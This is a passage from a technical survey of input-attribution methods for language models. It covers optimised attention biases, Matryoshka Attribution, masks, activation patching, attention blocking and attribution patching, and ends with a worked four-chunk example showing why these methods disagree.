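Adding the same constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. If every token has a bias, lowering all the biases equally therefore reduces the penalty without changing the model's output. As a result, the loss has no finite minimum, and the size of the scores depends partly on where the optimiser starts and when it stops. A version for chunks could avoid this by giving each chunk one bias and the question none, so that the question serves as a fixed reference.

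The scores measure how far extra attention to a token raises the target, so they can understate or overstate the effect of deleting it. Suppose a head already gives 98% of its attention to the sentence with the answer. A bias of 1 raises that share only to 99.3%, so the sentence gets a low score, although deleting it might stop the model from answering correctly. A second copy of the fact, which the model ignores, could get a high score because attending to it would also support the answer, even though deleting it would change nothing.

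One of their experiments shows the second kind of difference. A school maths problem said that 20% of a class of 20 students took contemporary dance and "25% of the remaining" took jazz. The model took 25% of all 20 students instead of the remaining 16, and got the final answer wrong. Adding a positive bias to "remaining" corrected the answer. If the correct answer is the target, this word should get a high score under Attention Bias Optimization because it had too little influence before.

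The same correction worked for 45 of 50 such problems. Zhang and colleagues chose problems in which the model had misread or missed a detail, and they hand-picked the words to emphasise, so the figure doesn't measure how often the method would find those words itself. The result does show that a bias can reveal evidence the model failed to use, which no deletion score could do.

The scores may also help find a sufficient set. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the 5% of tokens with the highest scores, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of questions about long documents correctly, compared with 36.2% for the next best method. When a single relevant message was hidden in a long prompt, the method also gave that message a larger share of its total score than competing methods did.

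### Matryoshka Attribution: learning an order

Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, trains one set of scores for masks of every size. It scores internal components of a model, such as attention heads and feedforward blocks, and the published results are all about components or weights, not chunks of text. The procedure for N components is:

1. Give every component a score of 0.
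2. Draw a budget k at random between 1 and N − 1, and pick a pair of inputs that call for different answers, an original and an altered version.
3. Find the number c for which the weights σ(sᵢ + c) add up to k, where sᵢ is the score of component i.
4. Run the model on the original input, but replace each component's output with a mixture. Its own output counts in proportion to its weight, and its output on the altered input makes up the rest.
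5. Compute the loss, which here is minus the difference between the logits of the original answer and the altered one.
6. Adjust the scores using the gradient of the loss, and go back to step 2.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every weight but leaves the order unchanged, so each smaller set is contained in the larger ones. The budget fixes the size of the mask, so there is no λ to choose.

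The first step has a close link to gradient methods. All scores start at 0, so every weight equals t = k/N, and the model runs at a point part of the way from the altered input's activations to the original's. Let Gᵢ(t) be the gradient times input of component i at that point, using the difference between its two outputs. With plain gradient descent, the first change in its score is proportional to

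t(1 − t) [Gᵢ(t) − G̅(t)],

where G̅(t) is the average over all components. One step therefore ranks components by gradient times input. Averaging over all budgets gives a form of integrated gradients in which the middle of the path counts most, because t(1 − t) is largest at t = 0.5. Subtracting the same average from every score doesn't affect the ranking.

The methods differ from the second step on. Low-scoring components are then replaced more fully than high-scoring ones, so the gradient measures what a component contributes when the less important ones are largely missing. In a test on whole components, the full method scored 2.06, compared with 1.33 when learning was switched off and 1.31 for a sampled form of integrated gradients, so most of its advantage on that measure came from learning.

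The test was the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of model and task. It keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the rest with their values from the altered input, and measures how much of the original logit difference remains. The score averages this over sets of kept components of different sizes. On the benchmark's secret test set, the version that scores connections between components got 5.6, and the second-best entry got 1.95.

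A score of 5.6 is far above 1, the score for a set that exactly reproduces the full model's logit difference. The method maximises that difference, so it learns to replace components that work against the answer, just as the keep loss drops the sentence about 1951. This helps to find what supports an answer, but it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour.

Arora and colleagues recognise the problem and add a second measure, compactness, which checks only whether the original answer still scores higher than the altered one and gives small sets more weight. On this measure, the lead mostly disappears. Matryoshka Attribution beat integrated gradients or came close behind it, depending on the type of component. On individual neurons, it fell behind when it drew all budgets equally often, and generally caught up or moved slightly ahead when it drew small budgets more often.

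The algorithm would be quite easy to apply to chunks, since it is already defined for inputs as well as internal components. Each chunk would have one score, and its weight would mix the chunk's embeddings with those of a replacement text of the same length. One training run would give the user a full ranking, from which they could pick the best chunks for any length limit.

The benchmark result would not carry over to chunk scores, because Arora and colleagues learn one ranking for a whole task from hundreds or thousands of input pairs, whereas a chunk score usually concerns a single input. A fixed order also works badly for some texts. Suppose chunk C alone raises the target to 0.6, while A and B raise it to 1 together but do nothing separately. The best single chunk is C and the best pair is A and B, so no single order gives both. If the budget is equally often one chunk or two, putting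 C first gives an average of 0.6, and putting A and B first gives 0.5. If C raised the target only to 0.4, the better order would start with A and B.

This conflict seems to be rare for components. When Arora and colleagues trained separate masks of different sizes with two older methods, an average of 97% of the components in a smaller mask also appeared in the larger ones with one method, and 90% with the other. The overlap may well be lower for chunks when a question combines facts from several documents.

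### Why one mask is not enough

Ties are the most basic problem. Suppose either A or B suffices, the target is m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, and λ = 0.3. If both weights start at exactly 0.5, gradient descent with the keep loss raises both to 0.7 and stops. If one starts slightly higher, the gap widens until that weight reaches 1 and the other reaches 0. Random noise can determine which of two identical sentences gets full credit, and the mask does not show that the other would have done equally well.

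Repeating the search from different random starts exposes such ties. If the mask keeps exactly one of the two copies in every run, and each copy in about half of the runs, they are probably substitutes. Removing the chosen chunk and searching again can also reveal alternatives.

The penalty λ can affect which chunks the mask keeps as much as the text does. If the answer needs both A and B, keeping both gives a loss of −1 + 2λ, and keeping neither gives 0. The best mask therefore contains both chunks when λ is below 0.5 and is empty when λ is above it. In the benchmark tests, a stronger penalty improved the older mask methods on compactness but lowered their main score. Training masks of many sizes and using the right one for each budget improved both measures, but took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka Attribution. Fixing the number of chunks, k, removes the penalty, but k must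 still be chosen, since a search for three chunks always returns three, even if only one matters.

Runs can also differ without exact ties. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisation varies between runs and examples. Matryoshka Attribution was mostly stable over three random seeds, but on one set of science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, its scores averaged 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.43. Training ten times as long raised its average on the validation set from 2.06 to 2.30, so the ranking was still changing when the standard run ended. Some variants trained with all-or-nothing masks did no better than a random order on one task, although they worked on most others.

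Off-distribution inputs are a bigger problem here than with leave-one-out. Removing one chunk may disrupt the model by accident, but an optimiser tries many altered inputs and keeps whichever gives the lowest loss. The remove objective can succeed by finding a few gaps that disrupt the model's output, even if the missing text had little to do with the answer. With mixed embeddings, the keep objective can find a blend that produces the response but matches no real text.

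Masking whole chunks makes this less likely than masking tokens, because twenty paragraph weights allow far fewer strange combinations than 5,000 token weights. Fong and Vedaldi made their masks coarse for the same reason. The result still needs to be checked on real text. The user can round the mask, delete the dropped chunks, and run the model again, then do the same with random sets of equal size. If the model still produces the response with the fractional weights but not after the deletion, the result depends on a property of the blended input, and the chunks kept by the mask are not sufficient on their own.

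## What does activation patching measure at a chunk's positions?

Activation patching copies internal activations between runs on two versions of the input. This shows part of how a chunk's content reaches the position where the answer begins, whereas a deletion score can show that the chunk affects the answer but not how. Copying the activations at all of the chunk's token positions, at one layer, gives a score for the chunk at that layer.

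### Three runs and a score

Take a prompt with three sentences, a question and the start of an answer: "The archive opens at nine. The Alder report is in the red folder. Visitors sign in at the desk. What colour is the folder with the Alder report? It is". The model should continue with "red". A corrupted version changes "red" to "blue" in the second sentence. The target D is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". Scoring the second sentence takes three runs:

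1. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt. The experimenter saves the residual stream at every position after every layer, and records D.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the "blue" version, and the experimenter records D again.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the "blue" version once more. At the chosen layer, the saved clean values overwrite the residual stream at every token of the second sentence. The later layers then run as usual and give a third value of D.

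The score is the share of the difference that the patch recovers:

R = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted).

If D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, R is 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the full preference for "red".

Scores can fall outside this range. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) patched models that count letters in words. In Qwen2.5-3B, restoring the clean output of one attention head in the last layer moved the target 10% to 15% in the wrong direction, so this head pushed the model away from the correct count. The researchers kept only pairs of prompts where D_clean exceeded D_corrupted by more than 0.5, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

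The effect of patching a chunk's tokens together can differ from the sum of the effects of patching them one at a time. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found that, in a model that answers questions about pictures, patching any single token between the word that named a shape and the colon before the answer couldn't change the answer. The paper concludes that the information passing from the word to the colon was spread over several tokens. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) patches all positions of a retrieved passage at once and scores the same fixed set of candidate answers after every patch, which is the natural way to score a chunk.

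### Restoring the answer or breaking it

The three runs above restore clean activations in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising instead inserts corrupted activations into a clean run and measures the share of D that disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising tests whether the activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether they are necessary to keep it.

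The two directions can give opposite scores. In the table, the corrupted version changes both chunks, A and B, and the patch replaces the embeddings of one of them.

| Case | Restore one chunk in the corrupted run | Corrupt one chunk in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 1 | 0 |
| The answer needs both | 0 | 1 |

The last column is a leave-one-out score with replacement text, so it misses repeated facts. Restoring a chunk's original activations detects them but misses chunks that are useful only together. Patching in both directions distinguishes the two cases, as the keep and remove masks do.

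A chunk can have a high restoration score without being the only source of the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against describing a patched set of activations as "the" mechanism, since other pathways may be equally sufficient. Restored activations can also include information from earlier positions. By the final layers of the clean run, the activations at the last position contain all the information needed for the answer, so restoring them recovers the whole answer, but this doesn't show that the word "is" at the end of the prompt is important.

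### What a patch can reach at each layer

The score depends heavily on the layer. In the folder example, the second sentence goes through these stages:

- **At the embeddings**, patching the sentence is exactly the same as changing "blue" back to "red" in the text. The score is 1. Every other chunk scores 0, because its embeddings are identical in the two runs.
- **In the early layers**, attention carries the colour from "red" to later tokens of the same sentence, such as "folder". A patch on "red" alone starts to lose its effect, but a patch on the whole sentence still recovers nearly everything.
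- **In the middle layers**, tokens in the third sentence, the question and the answer may read the colour. Restoring the second sentence now comes too late for any token that has already read "blue", so the score falls. The question's score may rise, although its text never changed.
- **In the late layers**, the last position has already read the colour. Restoring the second sentence has almost no effect on the answer.
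- **After the last layer**, the score is exactly 0, since there is no attention left to carry anything from the sentence to the last position.

The sentence can therefore score near zero at layer 25 even if it decided the answer. The score at the embeddings shows whether the difference between the two texts matters, and later scores show up to which layer its effect still depends on those positions. The first sentence scores 0 at every layer because it comes before the changed word, which can't affect activations at earlier positions in a left-to-right model.

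In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) measured such a handover in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between options instead of generating text. Its tokens can attend in both directions. Each option has a name, a one-sentence description and a marker token from which the model computes the option's score. In the corrupted version, each name stands next to another option's description. The target is the margin by which the option with the correct description outscores its best competitor. The table shows how much of this margin came back on 160 questions when the researchers restored one kind of token.

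| Restored tokens | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Descriptions | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The names lose their effect over the same layers in which the markers gain theirs. At layer 16 the two scores add up to 1.46, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The names' score starts below 1, probably because the researchers could restore only the 86% of names that had the same number of tokens in both versions.

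Written reasoning shows a similar pattern. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) patched three small models distilled from DeepSeek R1, using pairs of questions such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. In their main example, restoring the decisive token in the reasoning recovered up to about half of the logit difference. This effect faded in later layers, while an effect appeared at the tokens just before the final answer. Half is a substantial share for one token, because most of the other reasoning tokens also differed between the two versions and stayed corrupted.

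Information can also gather at one position inside a chunk. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, the best-known version of activation patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a model recalls facts about a named subject. The strongest early effect was usually at the last token of the name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same site in four newer models, followed by a late site at the answer position. There are exceptions, such as "Madame de Montesson", where the decisive word was "Madame". Patching the whole chunk avoids guessing which of its tokens holds the content.

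*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) restores a layer and all the layers after it to stop later layers from suppressing a brief signal. For a chunk, this would also prevent the restored positions from picking up corrupted content from other positions. It can't undo what other positions took in from the corrupted chunk before the first restored layer, so the drop in the later layers remains.

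### Choosing the corrupted version

Activation patching measures only the effect of what differs between the two runs. The descriptions in the table score about zero because their text was the same in both, but Laya still uses them. When Khan and colleagues kept information in the descriptions from reaching the markers in layers 14 to 17, the share of questions on which the model followed a misplaced name rose from 75% to 91% on two held-out sets of options, so the descriptions had been pulling the model towards the right option.

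The folder example has the same limitation. Changing "red" to "blue" tests where the colour goes, while changing "Alder" to "Birch" in the second sentence would test how the model finds the right report. Substituting an unrelated sentence would test both, along with much else. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring and a wider range of changes for confirming a hypothesis.

If the clean and corrupted inputs differ in only one chunk, patching at the embeddings always gives that chunk a score of 1 and the rest 0. Ranking several chunks requires either one corrupted input that changes all of them or a separate corrupted input for each. With separate inputs, the normalised score can't rank the chunks, because each one scores 1 at the embeddings. The unnormalised difference D_clean − D_corrupted measures how much each change affects the output.

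The two versions also need the same number of tokens, or at least a reliable way to match their positions. If "red" becomes "dark blue", everything after it shifts by one position, and the saved activations for "folder" are inserted at the wrong word. Zhang and colleagues padded their reasoning texts to equal lengths. A single-token replacement such as "blue" is simpler when one exists.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, address the related problem of combining results from inputs of different lengths. They divide each input into labelled spans, so that "war" in one example and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up the scores within each span and average over examples. The spans must come in the same order in every example. The choice of boundaries also matters. In a task about years, people put the first two digits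 and the last two in separate spans, while a language model that saw only the text put all four together. Small circuits found with the coarser division reproduced the analysed model's behaviour less well than those found with the human one. Each clean input must still be matched with its own corrupted version, because the method subtracts activations at corresponding positions.

### Noise, averages and the best constant

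Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name instead of writing a second text. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. They then restored clean activations one place at a time. This method works for any prompt, but the noisy vectors don't match any word.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared adding noise to the name with replacing it with a similar name of equal length. In GPT-2 XL, both the probability and the logit difference peaked in the middle layers with noise, but this peak was two to five times lower with replacement names. On a task where GPT-2 small had to work out which of two people received something, patching also identified different attention heads depending on the kind of corruption. With noise, one head that helps with the task appeared to harm it, because its usual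 attention pattern had largely disappeared. This is fairly good evidence that noise disrupts the model in addition to removing information. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the amount of noise also matters, because the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less than Meng and colleagues used.

Other replacements also need no second text. Zero ablation overwrites activations with zeros, mean ablation uses their average over many prompts, and resampling takes them from a random prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) argues that only the deletion of information about the input should count towards importance, but these values can also "spoof" the model by suggesting a different input or a combination that never occurs in training.

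Their remedy is to look for the replacement that does the least damage. For a part of the model A, optimal ablation uses the constant

a\* = argmin over a of E[ L(f(x with A set to a), f(x)) ],

where f(x) is the model's normal output, L measures how far the altered output is from it, and the average E runs over many prompts x. A constant carries no information about which prompt the model is reading. If another replacement that carries no such information does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing. In GPT-2 small, on the task with two people, the damage from the best constant was typically only 11% of the damage from zeros, 33% of the damage from averages and 18% of the damage from random prompts.

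Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the embeddings of the subject's name with a learned constant instead of noise. They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last position. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The learned constant therefore showed more precisely which attention layers bring the fact to the last position.

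This idea doesn't work for a single long prompt, because the best constant is then the original activation, which leaves the output unchanged and gives every chunk a score of zero. The method needs many prompts in which the chunk plays the same role, such as a retrieved document in a fixed template. For a single prompt, replacing the chunk with text of equal length is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the restored activations may still clash with the corrupted text around them, so it suggests patching unrelated activations as a control. When scoring chunks, an irrelevant chunk can serve as the control, as it does for deletion, if it also differs between the two versions of the prompt.

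### Relevant and distracting documents

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, applied patching to a question close to the subject of chunk scores: what makes a model cite a document? They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" together with one document. In the clean run, the document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. In the corrupted run, it stated an unrelated fact with the same structure and matching token lengths. The prompt ended just after the answer, and the target was the logit of an opening bracket, which starts a citation, minus the logit of a full stop.

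Corrupting the output of one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for a citation, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. This is the pattern to expect when several conditions must all hold, as in the case where the answer needs both A and B. Someone who only restored activations would have concluded that no head mattered much.

The activations at "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, although the question was identical in both runs. Restoring them was enough to bring the citation back, and corrupting them was enough to prevent it. In the clean run, they apparently encoded that the word also appears in the document. The document therefore influenced the output through a position outside it, and a chunk score at that layer would have attributed this influence to the question.

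van Dort and Heuss conclude that citations rely heavily on matching names, and may not show that the model took its answer from the document. The first half is plausible, but the comparison can't fully separate the two explanations. The distracting document lacked the name as well as the answer, so the runs differed in both. A document saying that Uganda lies in East Africa would keep the name and remove the answer. They do offer one further piece of evidence, which is that the activations at the answer itself were not among the most decisive for the citation.

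### An image method that patches into a neutral input

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) turns patching into a complete scoring method, though for images, not text. A vision transformer divides a picture into small squares. To score each square, the method takes the activations of that square and its neighbours from a run on the real picture, inserts them into a run on a blank picture, and records the score of the predicted class. The run on the blank picture is the corrupted run, so the method tests sufficiency.

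The researchers patch in a square's activations instead of placing the square itself in a blank picture. One square of a cat's fur means little alone, but its activations in the middle layers already reflect the rest of the cat. They patch only the first two-thirds of the layers, because in later layers each square's activations increasingly mix in the background. The method beat nine others on three of four image models and came second on the fourth, on a measure that combines the effects of removing the highest-scoring pixels first and of adding them first.

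For text, this approach would have the advantage that a chunk's activations may carry context from earlier chunks. The sentence "It is in the red folder" loses its meaning when it stands alone, but by the middle layers the activations at its tokens may encode what "it" refers to. This also makes the score harder to interpret, because a later chunk would get credit for information that came from an earlier one. Another difficulty is that text has no clear equivalent of a blank picture, as the experiments with placeholders showed.

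### Blocking attention to a chunk

Attention blocking, which section 2 described as a way to remove a chunk, can also show in which layers other positions take information from it. In only a few layers, the experimenter stops certain positions from attending to the chunk's tokens by setting those attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. This doesn't require a second text or matching token lengths.

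Khan and colleagues stopped each marker from reading its option's name in four layers at a time. Without blocking, the model followed a misplaced name on 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%, while accuracy with the names in their proper places hardly changed (90.3% before, 90.0% after). Blocking had much less effect when the four layers ended before layer 14 or started after layer 19. The layers where blocking had a large effect are roughly those in which the patching scores moved from the names to the markers, so the two methods agree. Blocking any single layer was not enough to produce this effect, which suggests that the markers read the names several times.

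*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-2 and for Mamba, which does not use standard attention. Blocking information from the subject's name to the last token in the later middle layers markedly lowered the probability of the right answer.

Attention weights alone are a poor substitute for these interventions. In Laya, the average attention weight from markers to names in a group of layers correlated with the effect of blocking that group (Spearman correlation 0.73). But an individual head's attention to the name had almost no correlation (0.01) with the effect of disabling that head.

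Blocking attention to a chunk has side effects. The softmax redistributes the lost weight among the remaining tokens, so the blocked position attends more to them. The chunk's content can also still reach that position through later chunks that attended to it. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* replaces the attention weights and the value vectors separately, to distinguish how much a position uses a passage from what information it takes from it.

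### When later layers compensate

Corrupting activations can also understate their importance because later layers partly compensate for the loss. On the task with two people, some attention heads in GPT-2 small do little until the heads that normally copy the right name are disabled, and then start copying it themselves. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this self-repair restores about 70% of a lost effect. If a head normally adds 3 to the logit difference, disabling it would lower the difference by only about 0.9.

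The same could happen with chunks. When one sentence's activations no longer supply a fact, later layers may use a second copy that they would not otherwise have used. As with facts the model learned in training, a small score then doesn't show that the model made little use of the first copy.

Path patching can limit this compensation by letting a patch affect only one chosen component, so other heads can't respond to it directly. Restoring activations in a corrupted run is another check, since it can find a chunk that is sufficient even when the model has a backup.

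### Attribution patching

Patching twenty chunks at each of 32 layers takes 640 patched runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these scores from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. It uses the same first-order approximation as gradient times input, applied to internal activations. For a chunk at one layer, the estimated change in the target is

Σ (aₜ′ − aₜ) · ∇ₜ f,

where aₜ is the activation at token t in the run that receives the patch, aₜ′ is its value in the other run, ∇ₜ f is the gradient with respect to aₜ in the receiving run, and the sum covers the chunk's tokens. Estimates for restoring therefore need gradients from the corrupted run, and estimates for corrupting need gradients from the clean run.

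*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two common reasons why this estimate misses important activations. The first is saturated attention. Suppose a position's attention score for the word "red" is 10 higher than for the only alternative. "Red" then gets more than 99.99% of the attention, and the gradient of its attention weight with respect to the score is about 0.00005. A patch that lowers the score by 12 would reduce the weight to 12%, but the linear estimate predicts a fall of only about 0.05 percentage points.

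Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the softmax exactly for each patched query or key (the vectors from which attention computes its scores) and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. The correction takes less compute than two ordinary runs. To study connections between positions, Haklay and colleagues similarly recompute an attention head's output with one position's key or value replaced, then use the gradient to estimate the effect on the target. Adding these estimates over a chunk's tokens would show which later positions read the chunk, and through which heads.

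The second problem is cancellation. An activation can affect the target both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2. A 10% error could change the estimated indirect effect to −1.98 and the estimated total to 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* addresses this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. When the dropped layer carries the opposing effect, the cancellation disappears. The method then averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small correction for the dropped layers. This makes an activation that matters less likely to score near zero, but the score no longer shows whether the activation supports or opposes the answer.

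Neither correction prevents cancellation between the tokens of a chunk. Haklay and colleagues measured the effect of this cancellation by ranking connections inside GPT-2 small with and without cancellation between positions. Among the top 1% of connections, 17% differed between the two rankings, compared with 4% when they used the same method on different samples of the data.

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates mainly to decide what to patch first. They then run exact patches on the highest-ranked candidates to remove false positives, and patch random groups of the rest to estimate how large a missed effect could be. Running exact patches on the top candidates is easy to do for chunks, because even a prompt with a hundred chunks has only a handful worth patching exactly, at a few layers.

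## Why do the four methods disagree on the same input?

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching, so when the two differ, the estimate is wrong. Many other disagreements arise because the methods measure different quantities. A made-up input with a known formula makes it easier to tell these two kinds of disagreement apart.

### Four chunks and one formula

A model reads four chunks and has to say which key someone needs to collect a parcel. Chunk A says that the green key opens room 12, and chunk B repeats this in other words. Chunk C says that the parcel is in room 12. Chunk D describes the canteen. The scalar target f is the logit of "green" minus the logit of "blue". Let a, b and c be the presence of the first three chunks, from 0 to 1, and suppose that

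f = 6 · c · min(1, a + b).

On the full input, f is 6. One copy of the fact about the key is enough, and neither copy helps without C. D doesn't appear in the formula, so every method gives it a score of 0.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 4 |
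| Linear fit over uniform subsets | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Preserving mask (share kept) | a | 1 − a | 1 |
| Destroying mask (share removed) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Restoring one chunk when all are absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupting one chunk when all are present | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Patching one chunk after later tokens have read it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic is short:

- Leave-one-out: without A, f = 6 × 1 × min(1, 0 + 1) = 6, so nothing is lost, and the same goes for B. Without C, f = 0, a loss of 6.
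- Gradient times input: at the full input a + b = 2, where min(1, a + b) is flat, so A and B have a slope of 0. The slope for C is 6 × min(1, 2) = 6.
- Integrated gradients: along the path from zero, a = b = c = α. The slope for A is 6α until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, which integrates to 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The slope for C is 12α up to 0.5 and 6 from there on, which gives 1.5 + 3 = 4.5.
- Shapley value: of the six orders in which A, B and C can enter, A raises f only in the order C, A, B. Its value is 6/6 = 1, and so is B's. C raises f by 6 in the four orders where A or B comes before it, so it gets 24/6 = 4.
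- Linear fit: adding A raises f by 6 when C is present and B is absent, which is true of a quarter of all subsets, so its weight is 1.5. Adding C raises f by 6 when A or B is present, which is true of three quarters, so its weight is 4.5.
- Preserving mask, with a penalty of 1 per unit kept: C plus one unit shared between A and B gives a loss of −6 + 2 = −4. Keeping all four chunks gives −6 + 4 = −2. Every split of the shared unit does equally well.
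- Destroying mask, with a penalty of 1 per unit removed: removing C gives 0 + 1 = 1. Removing both A and B gives 2, and removing nothing gives 6.
- Patching at the embeddings: in a run where every chunk is absent, restoring A gives 6 × 0 × 1 = 0 and restoring C gives 6 × 1 × 0 = 0. Corrupting one chunk at a time in the full run repeats the leave-one-out sums. These are raw changes in f, not shares of the total difference.
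- Late patching: the answer's position already has what it needs, so changes at the chunks' positions no longer reach it.

Leave-one-out, gradient times input and corrupting one chunk come from three different families and agree exactly. But all three change a single chunk while the others stay in place, so none of them detects that deleting A and B together would lower the output score by the full 6. Their agreement therefore shouldn't be counted as three separate confirmations that A and B are unimportant.

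Because a score has meaning only relative to its method's assumptions, Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. That is right for most of the table, except when someone uses one score to estimate another with less compute, because the estimate can be wrong. Their survey leaves out activation patching, where scores also depend on the direction of the patch and the layer.

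### One chunk against many

Four kinds of score in the table follow from a single formula, which gives the expected rise in f from adding a chunk when each of the others is independently present with probability t. Adding A raises f by 6 if C is present and B is absent, so the expected rise is 6t(1 − t). Adding C raises f by 6 unless A and B are both absent, so the expected rise is 6(1 − (1 − t)²).

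| Probability t | Rise from adding A | Rise from adding C | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Restoring one chunk |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Linear fit |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | Leave-one-out, corrupting one chunk |
| Average over 0 to 1 | 1 | 4 | Shapley value |

All of these methods measure the effect of adding a chunk, and they differ only in how much of the remaining context is already present. They measure different quantities, and none approximates another.

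An average can give a wrong prediction for a single deletion. In the example, the linear fit has a constant of −1.5, so it predicts that f falls to 4.5 without A, but f stays at 6. The fit still explains 73% of the variation in f across all subsets, so a good overall fit doesn't guarantee a good prediction close to the real input.

Whether the 1.5 is an error depends on what the method is meant to estimate. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) takes the leave-one-out scores as the goal and studies how many runs are enough to approximate all of them at once. Giving A a score of 1.5 would be a mistake for a method with that goal, but it would be the correct weight for ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random subsets.

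Integrated gradients also averages over contexts, but the other chunks are faded instead of missing. Halfway along the path, two half-present copies add up to one complete fact (0.5 + 0.5 = 1), whereas dropping each copy with probability one half loses both a quarter of the time. This is why A gets 0.75 from integrated gradients and 1 from the Shapley value. In the formula, two half-faded sentences work as well as one intact sentence, which may not be true of a real model.

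### The reference input

In the table, integrated gradients uses a blank context as its reference. If the reference instead keeps C's real embeddings and blanks only A and B, the slope for A is 6 until α reaches 0.5, so A and B each get 3. C gets 0, although it had the highest score before. The scores in the table divide up the effect of the whole context, while the new scores divide up the effect of learning about the key when the room is already known.

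Removal scores also depend on the reference. If we replace C with a sentence that puts the parcel in a room with a blue key, instead of deleting C, f might fall to −6, which would double C's score to 12.

Scores computed with different references measure different things. But if a reference is meant to stand for absence and the model reacts to it as strange input, as the general version of Gemma probably did with placeholder tokens, the score is a poor measure of absence. The choice of reference also affects which methods agree with one another. In tests on components, Arora and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of values from an altered input. With zeros, expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path, fell well behind AttnLRP.

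### Small changes against full ones

Gradient times input matches leave-one-out in the example only because f changes along a straight line as any one chunk fades out. Adding saturation to the formula breaks the match:

f = 6 · min(1, 2c) · min(1, a + b).

Now C has its full effect once it is half present. The full input still gives 6, and deleting C lowers the output by 6. But the slope for C at the full input is 0, so gradient times input scores every chunk 0. Integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 3.

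The zero gradient scores are correct for tiny changes. But people mostly use gradients on long inputs to approximate deletion with less compute, so when the two methods disagree, it is usually because the approximation is bad, not because they measure different things that are both worth knowing.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) measured how well a gradient method predicts the effects of real removals inside a model. They studied how a suggestion in the prompt, such as a hint that a story's author is in the wrong, affects a model's reasoning. They trained a small module that adds an edit to the residual stream at each token, so that the model's predictions for a fixed response match those it would make with the suggestion added or removed. They then used integrated gradients to divide the benefit among the edits, and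 switched off selected edits one at a time to measure their real effects.

The comparison used ten edits per sequence, the five with the largest scores and five chosen at random. The median Spearman correlation between score and real effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Edit size alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so the gradients added only a moderate amount of information on the DeepSeek model.

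These results concern edits at single tokens, and chunks may behave differently. The task was also easier than ranking every edit, because half of the edits chosen had unusually large scores. Part of the remaining gap would exist even without approximation error, because integrated gradients fades all the edits together, while the test removes one and leaves the rest.

### Necessity against sufficiency

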